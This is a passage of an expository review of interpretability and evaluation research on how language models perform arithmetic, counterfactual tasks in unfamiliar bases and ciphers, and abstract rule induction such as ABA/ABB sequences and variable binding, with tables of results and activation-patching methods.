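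The other kind is the close carry. In 11 + 19 the units add up to 10, and a model that misses the carry writes 2 as the first digit instead of 3. In 10 + 19 they add up to 9, and a model may carry when it shouldn't. These mistakes were far more common than other carrying errors. In Wen and colleagues' terms, a column that adds up to 9 or 10, including any carry from the right, gives the next digit a carry potential between 0.9 and 1.1. A slightly wrong estimate would matter in these cases, so the errors of much larger models fit the same explanation.

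The errors fit the school method less well. Someone who added column by column and sometimes forgot to carry would forget about as often when a column came to 15 as when it came to 10. But a system of overlapping heuristics could also have trouble near 10, so the errors don't show which procedure the model uses. Bie and colleagues found that mistakes on different close carries were roughly independent. If a model fails on each close carry with probability p, it gets all n right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 15 close carries and a p of 5 per cent, that is 46 per cent. This explains why long sums go wrong so often, but it would hold for any method with a small risk of error at each close carry. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro can also reason in text before they answer, so some of their mistakes may come from written working instead of a single forward pass.

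### Heuristics or an operation

Nikankin and colleagues argue that language models add using a collection of heuristics rather than an algorithm. Each neuron handles only certain numbers, and the answer comes from summing the neurons' contributions. These heuristics have a limited range and fail gradually, whereas the addition method taught in school works for numbers of any length.

On the other hand, a pocket calculator is also made of narrow parts. Each logic gate responds to two or three binary digits, no gate adds whole numbers, and the display holds only eight or ten digits. We still say the calculator adds, because the parts together give the right total throughout its range. Some of Llama's 28 adding neurons, such as those that respond to even and odd numbers, would also count as heuristics on Nikankin and colleagues' list. The two studies used closely related models, and to some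 extent they describe the same kind of neuron at different levels.

The evidence on adding months suggests an operation with a limited range. The model represents the total separately from the question and the answer, and copying the total between tasks has the predicted effect. Unrelated associations between questions and months would not explain why copying the total from "6 + 8 =" into a month question produces February. The evidence is weaker for Claude's addition. The look-up feature works in several settings, but researchers haven't shown that the total itself can be moved between tasks. For long sums in frontier models, the only evidence is the pattern of errors.

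These results don't show whether the adding step would work for numbers that were never added in the model's training text. Feucht and colleagues tested plain sums of numbers from 1 to 100, and most of the 10,000 possible pairs probably appear somewhere in Llama's training text. Neurons that respond at regular intervals don't look much like a table with a separate entry for each pair, but training on those pairs could still have shaped them to work only for numbers in that range. A stricter test would change the rule of addition so that remembered sums give wrong answers.

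## Arithmetic with a changed rule or invented digits

A changed-rule test keeps the form of a familiar task but alters the rule, so remembered answers become wrong. For example, 27 + 16 is 43 in ordinary arithmetic but 44 in base 9, where we carry at nine instead of ten. The units add up to thirteen, which is one nine plus four, so we write 4 and carry 1. The next column is then 2 + 1 + 1 = 4.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, call such tasks counterfactual. They write a task as a function f_w(x), where x is the question and w is the conditions that apply to it, such as the number base. Unlike most tests, which vary x, theirs vary w. A model with a general procedure for addition should do about as well in base 9 as in base 10 if the sums are equally hard.

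A wrong answer can have three quite different causes, and each needs its own control.

- The model has not learned the new rule, or what the new symbols mean. A simpler question about the rule can check this. Wu and colleagues asked for the next number, which after 18 in base 9 is 20. A model that answers 19 is still counting in base 10.
- The model has learned the rule but falls back on the usual one. The control is a version that is just as hard but more familiar, or one whose symbols have no usual meaning. The wrong answers help too, since habit would produce 43 but not 54.
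- The model follows the new rule but slips in the calculation. The control is the same calculation in ordinary notation, because models also get long ordinary sums wrong, as Bie and colleagues found.

### Number bases and letter ciphers

In 2023, Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 a thousand two-digit addition problems in each of five bases. The table shows the percentage it got right and its score on the next-number check.

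| Condition | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No written steps | 82.3 | 23.4 | 100.0 | 38.4 | 63.0 |
| Written steps | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| Written steps and 16 examples | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |
| Next number | 98.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |

GPT-4 could usually give the next number in base 9, so it had some ability to work in that base. Difficulty doesn't explain the differences in accuracy between bases well either. Wu and colleagues accept that base 9 produces slightly longer sums and that base 11 needs an extra digit symbol. But base 16 needs six extra symbols, and without examples GPT-4 did better in base 16 than in base 9 or 11. Bases 8 and 16 are common in computing, so they probably appeared more often in its training data. Given 16 worked examples, GPT-4 did about equally well in bases 9, 11 and 16, which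 suggests that it could largely follow the rule in a rare base but needed more examples. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model.

Training on the new rule doesn't always fix the problem. *Case-Based or Rule-Based* (2024) reports that Llama-2-7B, after fine-tuning on base-9 addition, still failed on a region of the test problems, usually when both numbers had a 4 in the hundreds place. The paper suggests that the model had not learned that 400 follows 388 in base 9.

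Newer models still do worse in unfamiliar bases. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight reasoning models 32 attempts at each problem, with numbers of up to ten digits. Every model solved every base-10 addition at least once, but the average model failed all 32 attempts on 40 per cent of the base-7 multiplications. First-attempt accuracy can also understate a model's ability. The smallest model, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, got 8 per cent of three-digit base-7 additions right first time but solved 98 per cent within 32 attempts. A model with an 8 per cent chance of success on every attempt would solve 93 per cent within 32 attempts, so this model may be unreliable at following the rule rather than unable to follow it.

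Letter-shift ciphers provide a similar test. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?", an example from *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). The most common version online is rot-13, a shift of 13, which people use to hide spoilers. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) uses ciphers to separate memorisation from reasoning because the task is simple. Decoding "FDW" with a shift of 3 only requires moving each letter back three places, which gives "CAT".

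Models from 2023 were much better at decoding rot-13 than rot-12. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) then tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model. When the hidden message was likely English text, o1-preview did about equally well with both shifts, though it used far more tokens for rot-12. On less likely messages, it did better with rot-13. A model can therefore score equally on two versions of a task simply because both are easy.

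However, rot-13 is also slightly easier than rot-12. Since 13 is half the alphabet, shifting a letter the wrong way still gives the right result, which isn't true of rot-12. The effect of a message's likelihood isn't confounded by such a difference in difficulty, because likelihood has no bearing on how to decode the message. Across messages of varying likelihood, o1-preview's accuracy ranged from 47 to 92 per cent.

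### Off-by-one addition

In *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025), models had to infer the new rule from examples. The prompt lists sums such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5 and ends with "3+3=". The ordinary answer is 6, but a model that follows the examples adds one more and answers 7. Ye and colleagues tested six open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on numbers up to 999. The right answer never appeared among the examples, so the models couldn't copy it. All six did better with more examples, and Llama-3 8B and Phi-4 were nearly perfect after eight.

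Ye and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible in Gemma-2 9B, using single-digit numbers. They ran the model on the off-by-one prompt and on the same prompt with ordinary sums, and copied the output of one head at a time from the ordinary run into the other. (Their method, path patching, is a form of activation patching that controls which later parts of the model the change can reach.) Let D be the model's raw score for 6 minus its raw score for 7. The effect of a copy is

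$$r = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{off-by-one}}}{D_{\text{off-by-one}} - D_{\text{ordinary}}}$$

A value of 0 means the copy made no difference, and −100 per cent means it fully restored the preference for 6. One head in layer 39 scored −27 per cent by itself.

They found three groups of heads and propose that these work as follows.

1. After "1+1=", the early layers have already drafted the answer 2, but the next token is 3. At the 3, the first group looks back to the "=" and records the mismatch.
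2. At the final "=", the second group looks back to the answers in the examples, picks up the recorded mismatch and writes "add one" into the residual stream. Ye and colleagues call these function induction heads, because they resemble the induction heads that copy tokens.
3. The third group, in the last two layers, combines this with other information to produce the answer.

To test this, Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of six function induction heads with their outputs from the ordinary run. With 16 examples in the prompt, accuracy on off-by-one addition fell from 86 per cent to zero, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads had little effect. They found similar groups of heads in two Llama models and in Mistral-7B, though the third group was less clear in Mistral.

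Ye and colleagues added the heads' outputs to prompts such as "2=2, 3=", which contain no addition. Nine heads together had the effect of adding one, but no single head did this. For a number x, one head made x + 1 more likely, another made x less likely, and a third made all digits greater than x more likely. This is rather like the bag of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found in ordinary addition.

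The replacement experiment suggests that the model computes the ordinary sum separately from the added 1. But both runs ended with "3+3=", so the copied outputs could have contained the answer 6. A stricter test would be to copy the sum from an ordinary run on "2+2=" into the off-by-one run on "3+3=", before the function induction heads act. If the heads add 1 to whatever sum they receive, the model should answer 5.

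The same heads also help with other tasks. Ye and colleagues repeated the replacement on off-by-two addition, on quiz questions where the model must give the letter after the right option, on a cipher with a shift of 2, and on base-8 addition. Accuracy dropped substantially on all four, though the model kept some of its ability on the quiz and the cipher. These drops are good evidence that the mechanism is not a set of memorised wrong sums. The heads handle letters as well as numbers, which complicates the idea of a typed step. If they have a fixed kind of input, it must be something like "an item in a known order". The detailed analysis used only ten digits, so it can't show whether the step works for every number.

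The model seems to do base-8 addition by adding in base 10 and then sometimes adjusting the result. Ye and colleagues gave it 100 problems of each of three types.

| Base-8 sum | Ordinary answer | Adjustment needed | Correctly handled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 + 16 = 76 | 76 | None | 93 |
| 13 + 35 = 50 | 48 | Both digits | 16 |
| 25 + 16 = 43 | 41 | Last digit | 14 |

Most of the errors were ordinary base-10 answers. With the function induction heads replaced, the model left the ordinary answer unchanged in all 300 cases. The model could apply a shift, but it mostly failed when the shift depended on a condition. The first row also shows why experimenters should leave out problems with the same answer under both rules, or at least count them separately. A model that ignored the new rule would get all of them right.

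### Words in place of digits

*Semantic Deception* (De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) keeps the rules of addition but replaces the notation. Each prompt gives a dictionary that assigns a new symbol to every digit and to the plus and equals signs, then a calculation in those symbols. In one prompt, "what" means 3, "is" means 4, "the" means 8, "capital" means 2, "of" means 5 and "France" means plus. The calculation reads "what is the capital of France , answer in one word", which means 34825 + 6071. The right answer is 40896, in digits or in the new symbols, not "Paris".

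The experiment used the same five sums with five types of symbols, and each prompt was run ten times. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Symbols | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek v3 | DeepSeek r1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense strings | 94 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| Unrelated words | 90 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| A statement | 82 | 100 | 100 | 82 |
| A request for a longer answer | 60 | 100 | 94 | 60 |
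| A question with a one-word answer | 40 | 94 | 88 | 40 |

GPT-4o and r1 have identical scores in the last four rows, which may be a copying error.

The nonsense strings are a good control because they require the same translation and the same sums. The high scores in the first row show that neither was too hard for the models, so the lower scores further down must come from the words. But the models rarely answered the question in the words instead of doing the sum. GPT-4o attempted the sum every time, even when it got only 40 per cent right. On the one-word questions, r1 attempted the sum in 74 per cent of runs, answered the question in 10 per cent and made no attempt in the rest.

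One example suggests that the attempted sums may have gone wrong when the models translated words into digits, not when they added. De Leeuw and colleagues also gave the prompt about France to o3, a newer model, which answered 9496. That is 3425 + 6071, so o3 seems to have dropped the 8, which the dictionary writes as "the", and then added correctly. De Leeuw and colleagues took the answer as a failure to add. Asking models to translate the sentence into digits without adding would show how common such errors are.

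Meaning may not be the only cause. Phrases such as "answer in one word" are also instructions, and could have led a model to write less working. De Leeuw and colleagues acknowledge that this wording may have affected the results. There were only five sentences of each type, so always solving three instead of two would raise a model's score from 40 to 60 per cent. Their significance tests treat the ten runs of each sentence as independent evidence, much like treating 50 variants of one word problem as 50 separate problems. They conclude that language models have no genuine reasoning capacity, which is hard to reconcile with o1's scores of 94 to 100 per cent.

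In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) found much larger failures with a similar change. When they replaced digits with symbols, such as Y for 7, accuracy fell to 7.5 per cent or less. Giving the models explicit rules for addition lowered performance by 29.49 per cent, and asking for an explanation before the answer didn't help. They conclude that models add by pattern matching. But their numbers went up to 2⁶⁴, which has 20 digits, while the sums in *Semantic Deception* had three to five. A model has many more chances to mistranslate a digit in a long number, so length may explain much of the difference.

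Transformers can learn to work with symbols that have no fixed meaning if they are trained on tasks that require it. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, trained small transformers on sequences of arithmetic facts in which each token's meaning changed from one sequence to the next. The models reached almost perfect accuracy and could also handle algebraic systems that were not in their training data. They used three methods. If a sequence contained the answer to b + k, they could copy it for k + b. They recognised the element that, like zero in addition, leaves other elements unchanged. They also worked out which elements belonged to the system and ruled out answers that didn't fit. These methods don't depend on what a token usually means, but each uses a particular property of the system, and none works like the column addition people learn at school.

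### Puzzles about number systems

In the previous tests, the prompt either stated the new rule or gave examples of one simple change. Number puzzles from linguistics contests are harder because the solver has to work out both the values of the words and the operations that join them. French forms 29 as 20 + 9 (*vingt-neuf*), while Bengali forms it as 30 − 1.

*Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (Bhattacharya, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025) adapts puzzles from ten languages and replaces the words with invented ones. In one, based on the Pacific language Drehu, "masaad pagig nge masaad opbob" equals 31. Masaad is 1, pagig is 20 and opbob is 10, so the phrase means 1 × 20 + 1 + 10. The paper also presents each puzzle with the operations marked, as in "(masaad × pagig) + masaad + opbob = 31", and in two more versions that replace ×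 and + with Greek letters or invented words.

With the familiar signs, o1-mini solved nearly all the puzzles, and a small DeepSeek model also improved significantly. Neither model solved the puzzles consistently without them. Unfamiliar signs didn't reliably help, and when the number words were also invented, o1-mini did worse with unfamiliar words for the operations than with no signs. All the marked versions of the Drehu puzzle had the same brackets, so the brackets can't explain why the familiar signs helped.

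The version with familiar signs is a control for calculation, and o1-mini succeeded on it, so it could do the arithmetic. It could not reliably work out which operations the puzzle used. Bhattacharya and colleagues take this as evidence that models cannot infer the hidden structure of numerals as people can. But marking the operations also removes much of the puzzle, and they did not test people on the same versions. Earlier research had found that unfamiliar words for operations make these puzzles harder for people too.

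o1-mini also relied partly on what it remembered about real languages. Naming the language helped it with the unmarked puzzles more than explaining that numerals can contain hidden additions and multiplications. Because the number words were invented, the name could help only if the model already knew something about that language's numerals, such as that Drehu counts in twenties.

Bhattacharya and colleagues also checked whether unfamiliar bases were the obstacle, using simple puzzles in bases from 4 to 19. GPT-4o and o1-mini solved them all. In the basic template, AB is 51, AC is 57 and DB is 41, and the model has to find DC. Replacing B with C adds 6, so DC is 47, whatever the base. If the puzzles in other bases followed this template, models could solve them without working out the base. A better control would ask for a number that can't be found by comparing the examples this way.

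## Completing sequences that follow an ABA or ABB rule

A model can rely much less on memory when completing a sequence of arbitrary words than when adding in base 9, where it can still draw on what it learned about ordinary sums. For example, a prompt might give two examples, "lamp river lamp" and "cloud seven cloud", followed by the unfinished "door green". The examples follow the rule ABA, in which the third word repeats the first, so the answer is "door". If the examples were "lamp river river" and "cloud seven seven", the rule would be ABB and the answer would be "green". Marcus and colleagues used the same two patterns in a 1999 study of rule learning in seven-month-old infants.

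Experimenters pick the words at random and don't reuse any across examples. The unfinished sequence is the same under both rules, so no association between "door" and "green" can favour the right answer. The model has to identify whether the examples repeat their first or second word and apply the same pattern to two new words.

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave this task to Llama 3.1 70B, using random tokens such as "iac" and "ptest". The model got 95 per cent right after two examples. They propose that the model does the task in three stages, each carried out by a different group of attention heads.

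An attention head computes three vectors at each position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at earlier positions, and copies the values from the positions that match best. In the first example above, the three stages of the proposal would go like this.

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, take in words and put out roles. At the second "lamp", the query matches the key of the first "lamp". The value that the head copies holds the place of the matching word in the example and not the word itself, so the output stands for A.
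2. Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, take in roles and put out a role. At the end of the prompt, they read the A that the first stage wrote at the last word of each example, and predict that A comes next.
3. Retrieval heads, in the late layers, take in a role and put out a word. They use A to locate the word that fills this role in the unfinished example, and copy "door".

The role acts as a pointer because it is stored in one place and refers to a word stored in another. This requires variable binding, since the model must already have linked "door" to A. Yang and colleagues assume the model has made this link, based on earlier studies of binding in pretrained models.

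### One word in two roles

The main experiment is a version of activation patching with a carefully chosen pair of prompts.

| | First example | Second example | Unfinished | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context 1 (ABA) | lamp river lamp | cloud seven cloud | door green | door |
| Context 2 (ABB) | river lamp lamp | seven cloud cloud | green door | door |

Each example ends with the same word in both contexts, and so does the completed sequence. But "lamp" plays role A in the first context and role B in the second.

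To test for symbol abstraction heads, Yang and colleagues copied a head's output at the final "lamp" and "cloud" from context 2 into context 1. If the output encodes the word or the finished answer, the model's answer should not change. If it encodes the role, the model should treat the examples as ABB and answer "green". Like the ten in the glorp example, "green" is wrong in both original contexts, so the patch can't have copied it as a ready-made answer.

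The same pair of contexts tests for symbolic induction heads, with the copy made at the end of the prompt. For retrieval heads, both contexts follow the same rule and only the last two words are swapped, so the answers are "door" and "green". This test is weaker because "green" is also the right answer in the context that supplied the copy, so any component that carried the finished answer would pass.

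Yang and colleagues measured each effect with a causal mediation score, which is how far the patch moves the model from the old answer towards the predicted one:

$$s = \big(f(c^*)[y^*] - f(c^*)[y]\big) - \big(f(c)[y^*] - f(c)[y]\big)$$

Here c is the original context, c* is the same context with the patch, y is the old answer ("door") and y* is the predicted new one ("green"). The function f gives the model's raw score for a word. Suppose the model scores "door" at 14 and "green" at 10 before the patch, and 12 and 11 after it. The score for "green" minus the score for "door" rises from −4 to −1, so s is 3. The model would still answer "door", so a positive s doesn't mean that the answer changed.

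When they patched whole layers, the roles mattered in early layers at the last word of each example and in middle layers at the end of the prompt. The word itself mattered in later layers at the end of the prompt. They then scored individual attention heads and kept only those whose scores were too high to be due to chance. Fairly few heads passed, and these fell into the same three stages.

### Attention, similarity and ablation

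The heads also attend where the proposal predicts. Symbol abstraction heads attend from the last word of an example to its first word under ABA and its second under ABB. From the end of the prompt, symbolic induction heads attend to the last word of each example, and retrieval heads attend to the word that should come next.

Yang and colleagues also compared the heads' outputs across prompts. Outputs that represent a role should be similar whenever the role is the same, even if the words differ, while outputs that represent a word should be similar whenever the word is the same. The table gives the correlation between the observed similarities and each prediction.

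| Heads | Same role | Same word |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The outputs of the symbol abstraction heads therefore still contain some information about the word. Yang and colleagues trained a probe to identify the role from the outputs of the first two groups of heads, then tested it on prompts with entirely different words. The probe was right more than 98 per cent of the time, so part of each output represents the role in the same way for all these words.

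Finally, they switched heads off, starting with the highest-scoring ones. For each of the three groups, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead switched off the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost all of the model's heads to have the same effect. This shows that the model needs these heads for the task, but it may need them for much else too, since many tasks presumably depend on heads that copy words.

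Yang and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. All nine had heads of all three kinds and completed the sequences almost perfectly when given ten examples. Four older GPT-2 models did poorly and showed little sign of symbol abstraction heads.

### Does the role depend on the words?

Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, tested whether such patches change the answer as well as the scores. With one example in the prompt, Gemma 2-2B followed the ABA rule 17 per cent of the time. Copying the outputs of all three groups of heads from a run with ten examples raised this to 88 per cent. But copying the outputs of the retrieval heads alone raised it to 67 per cent. Both runs contained the same words, so much of the improvement may have come from transferring the answer itself.

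Another of Wessel's tests avoids this problem by copying only the symbolic induction heads, from a run that follows the same rule but shares no words with the prompt. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on ABA from 60 to 83 per cent, the same gain as copying from a run with the same words. Copying from a run with different words gave 69 per cent of the same-word improvement in Gemma 2-2B and about half in Qwen 3-4B. This is the best evidence that the middle stage carries a role rather than a word, at least in Llama. In the other two models, the signal seems partly tied to the words.

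Changing the format of a prompt may matter more than changing its words. Yang and colleagues found that symbolic induction heads are largely the same heads that produce function vectors (a correlation of 0.86). A function vector represents the task demonstrated by the examples in a prompt, and adding it to the residual stream can make a model perform that task without examples. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied these vectors for seven relations between words, such as opposites and plurals. A relation's vector had almost nothing in common with the vector taken from multiple-choice examples of the same relation. The vector for opposites taken from French prompts also made Llama 3.1 70B more likely to produce French words.

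Opiełka and colleagues found heads that represent a relation similarly in every format, but in each of four models, at most four of the top 20 such heads were also among the 20 that most affected the answer. They didn't test ABA sequences, but Yang and colleagues used only one fixed layout for the sequence task, so nobody knows whether the role would stay the same if "lamp ^ river ^ lamp" were replaced with, say, a sentence about three people in a queue.

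Yang and colleagues also looked for the three stages in two other tasks. In a letter-string task, "i j k" becomes "i j l" and the model must change "w x y" in the same way. In the other task, the model must give synonyms or opposites. The stages came in the same order, but often in different heads. Symbolic induction heads' scores for synonyms and for opposites correlated at −0.63, so heads that mattered for one tended not to matter for the other. The model seems to reuse a general plan across tasks more than a single operation.

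### Training small models from scratch

Researchers can't vary the training data of a pretrained model, so they can't use one to find out why the mechanism developed. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) reports that even a two-layer model can learn an abstract sequence template. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained many small models on the ABA/ABB task, varying the data and the architecture.

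The standard model in the experiments was a 12-layer transformer the same size as GPT-2 Small. It received one complete example followed by two more tokens, and had to predict the next one. If the tokens are written as numbers, the prompt "49 13 49 7 22" follows the ABA rule, so the answer is 7.

Li and Webb found three heads in an early layer that behaved like symbol abstraction heads, but they did not find the other two types. Instead, at the last position, the model keeps the 7 and the 22 in separate sets of directions, one for each role. Later layers rotate the vector under one rule but not the other, so the correct token ends up in the directions that determine the output. The small models therefore infer the rule much as Llama does, but apply it differently.

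To measure how far a model relies on roles, they average the residual stream at the third token over 1,000 ABA prompts, and do the same for 1,000 ABB prompts. Call the averages e_A and e_B. For a new ABA prompt, they change the vector z at the third token, in every layer at once:

$$z \leftarrow z - e_A + e_B$$

For an ABB prompt they do the reverse. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the edited model gives exactly the answer the other rule would give. In the example, the answer must change from 7 to 22. Both averages come from prompts built from the same tokens, so the tokens cancel out, leaving mostly the rule. This makes the flip rate a stricter test than copying a vector from a single prompt. Unlike the causal mediation score, it counts only changed answers.

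The flip rate rose with every kind of variety in the training data.

| What varied | Least variety | Flip rate (%) | More variety | Flip rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 200 | near 0 | 100,000 | 100 |
| Vocabulary | 50 tokens | 0 | 500 tokens | close to 100 |
| Rules (with 100 tokens) | 2 | 5 | 10 | 95 |
| Tokens tied to one role | all | near 0 | none | 98 |

The first row isn't very informative because models trained on 200 examples failed on new prompts altogether, so they couldn't have given the other rule's answer either. In the third row, the ten rules use examples of five tokens, such as ABCBA, while the two rules use examples of three. The longer examples may account for part of the difference.

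### Right answers without a role

The last row gives the most important result. Li and Webb restricted a share of the tokens to a single role each during training, so that half of these tokens appeared only as A and half only as B. When every token is restricted this way, the model can identify the rule from the third token alone, without comparing it with the first two.

On new prompts of the same kind, accuracy stayed close to its maximum at every level of this role-token bias, but the flip rate fell from 98 per cent to near zero across those levels. So two models can do equally well on a test while only one of them uses a role that an experimenter can swap. Asking more questions like those in the training data would not reveal the difference.

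The reversed-role test can reveal whether a model relies on the roles that tokens had in training. It swaps those roles, so tokens that had always been A become B, and vice versa. Models trained on 100 tokens failed this test if trained with full bias but passed if trained without bias. Models trained on large vocabularies passed at every level of bias.

Passing the reversed test is weaker evidence that a model follows the abstract rule than it looks. If the A-only tokens are red and the B-only tokens are blue, an ABA prompt in training is "red blue red, red blue", and the answer is the red token at the start of the second group. The reversed prompt is "blue red blue, blue red", and the answer is the blue token at the start of the second group. A model that has learned "if the third token is red, give the first token of the second group, and if it is blue, give the second" will fail. But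 a model that has learned "give the token in the second group whose colour matches the third token" will pass, though it never compares one token with another. Both models would fail if the colours were reversed in the example but not in the unfinished part.

On ordinary prompts, a biased model's ABA and ABB averages would differ simply because one comes from red tokens and the other from blue, so Li and Webb also measured the flip rates for this experiment on reversed prompts. But the heavily biased models with small vocabularies got reversed prompts wrong even before the edit, so the low flip rate may partly reflect a general failure on those prompts.

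### Late emergence

Li and Webb measured the flip rates for vocabulary size and number of rules when each model first reached 95 per cent accuracy. When they kept training the models that had vocabularies of 50 or 100 tokens, the flip rate eventually rose sharply. With 50 tokens, the rise came after about 6.5 times as many steps as the model had needed to reach that accuracy. The models first learned a statistical solution that worked on new prompts, and only much later developed the role-based one. This resembles grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training data suddenly starts to generalise after long further training.

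A much smaller model, with two layers and half a million parameters, skipped the first phase. It took longer to learn the task, but its flip rate was already 96 per cent when it became accurate, compared with 0 per cent for the standard model. Li and Webb think it was too small to hold the statistical solution. They leave open whether large language models, which train on mixed data for far longer, go through similar phases.

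### Networks without attention

Attention seems well suited to this task because comparing queries with keys is a natural way to detect a repeated word. Li and Webb removed three features of the transformer, one at a time, by giving each position its own MLP weights, making queries, keys and values identical, and replacing the query-key comparison with a small learned network. The flip rate was 100 per cent in the first two cases and about 90 per cent in the third.

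Li and Webb then trained an MLP without attention that receives the whole sequence as one long vector. It needed about twice as many training steps as the transformer, but reached a flip rate of 100 per cent in all five runs. They conclude that varied data, rather than the architecture, is the main cause of symbolic mechanisms.

The two flip rates measure slightly different things. In the transformer, the edit changes only the third token's vector. An MLP keeps no separate vector for each token, so the edit changes its entire state, in every layer. A high flip rate in the MLP therefore shows that the network has a signal for the rule that works across tokens, but not that it assigns a role to the third token. Li and Webb say it is still an open question how the MLP does the task.

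Li and Webb's result also seems to contradict a theorem, but both can be true. In *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023) proved that MLPs trained by the usual methods cannot generalise such rules to symbols absent from the training data, however much data there is. They present this as support for Marcus's criticism of neural networks. Li and Webb drew their test tokens from the training vocabulary, so the combinations were new but each token had appeared many times in training.

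Transformers do better on the stricter test but still fail part of it. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that a wide enough transformer can learn to classify sequences of unseen symbols, for example by whether two symbols are the same, if its training data are varied enough. They also proved that transformers with large embeddings (the vectors that stand for tokens) fail to output an unseen symbol, even when the task is only to copy it. A model would have to output an unseen symbol to complete an ABA sequence with a new token. Adding one trainable number to each attention head fixes the problem.

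### Binding names to attributes

Li and Webb repeated parts of the study on a second task. For example, the prompt "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" gives two people an attribute each and then repeats one name, so the answer is "tall". The experiment used arbitrary tokens and paired them anew in every prompt. The model could solve this task by giving both members of a pair the same label, then looking up the label of the person named at the end. To test this, Li and Webb subtracted the average vector for one label at the last position and added the average vector for the other. In the example, a flip would mean that the model answers "friendly" instead of "tall".

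The flip rate was 100 per cent for both a transformer and an MLP. It fell to 44 per cent under full bias, where some tokens appeared only as names and the rest only as attributes, and to 23 per cent with a vocabulary of five tokens. Variety therefore matters here too, though full bias had less effect than in the ABA/ABB task. With only two pairs, the labels may only mean "first pair" and "second pair".

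### Whether the word "symbolic" is justified

Yang and colleagues take their results as evidence that language models do more than retrieve something close to their training data. Griffiths and colleagues, who include an author of both ABA/ABB studies, also accept that one can read such representations as forms of symbol processing. Under the working definition, the case is good on several points. The role is distinct from the word that fills it, it exists separately from the input and the answer, and changing it changes the answer in the predicted way.

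The operation is very small, though, because the role has only two possible values and determines only which of two words to copy. Wessel describes the task as essentially a table with three columns and a copy operation. The role may also be just a position in the sequence. In the unfinished example, A is always the first word and B is always the second, so retrieving the value of A is equivalent to copying the first word.

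Yang and colleagues used four-word rules such as AABA and ABCB to test what determines where symbolic induction heads attend. The heads' keys and queries correlated much more strongly with a word's position in the example (0.73 and 0.63) than with the role of the word before it (0.29 and 0.33). So at least part of the mechanism relies on position. This could still be a rule, since it works for any words, but a narrower one than "find whatever fills role A".

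A better task would separate a token's role from its position. Boix-Adserà and colleagues describe one in which the model names the token that appears most often in a sequence of three. The answer is "lamp" for "lamp lamp river", "lamp river lamp" and "river lamp lamp", so no single position always holds the answer. An experimenter could look for a vector that represents "the repeated word" and test whether swapping it works wherever that word appears. Invented words that span several tokens would also help, because the model would have to link a role to the whole word.

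A broader test would also require the model to apply a rule more than once. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (Russin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used comparisons, such as working out that Leo is taller than Zoe from a chain of statements about other people. Distant pairs should be easier for a model that already has the items in order, because their ranks differ more, but harder for a model that works through the statements one by one, because they take more steps.

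Of 18 language models, 15 did better on distant pairs for familiar facts, such as the populations of countries, and worse on distant pairs for invented facts in the prompt. Forty human volunteers, tested on one order they had learned and on new ones, showed the same reversal. Unlike the ABA/ABB task, this test can provide evidence for either strategy in the same model. But accuracy would fall with distance under almost any method that has to combine more statements for distant pairs, so the pattern doesn't show that a model applies one rule repeatedly. To show that, an experimenter would have to find an intermediate conclusion inside the model, such as "Leo is taller than Owen", reverse it, and check whether the final answer changes.

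## Following variables through programs and objects through stories

Looking up a variable in a computer program can mean applying one rule several times in a row. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small transformer on nothing but this task. Here is a short program of the kind they used:

```
t = 7
r = t
m = 4
p = m
k = p
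s = p
#k:
```

The last line is a query for the value of k. Since k = p, p = m and m = 4, the answer is 4, which takes three steps to find. The other lines are distractors. One chain leads from r through t to 7, so the model can't just report the only number in the program. The line "s = p" branches off the correct chain.

The real programs had 16 assignments and a question, with answers one to four steps away. Wu and colleagues (not the team behind *Reasoning or Reciting?*) made sure most programs contained several long chains, because otherwise a model could succeed by always giving the number at the end of the longest chain.

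Their transformer had 12 layers and 37.8 million parameters and trained on 450,000 programs. For the first 800 training steps its accuracy was about 12 per cent, close to that of guessing a digit. It then rose quickly to 56 per cent and stayed there for thousands of steps. During this phase the model mostly gave the number on the first line, or sometimes the one on the second. The first line always contains a number, because it has no earlier variable to refer to, and long chains often start there. In the program above, this shortcut gives the wrong answer, 7. From about step 34,000, accuracy climbed again, to over 99 per cent.

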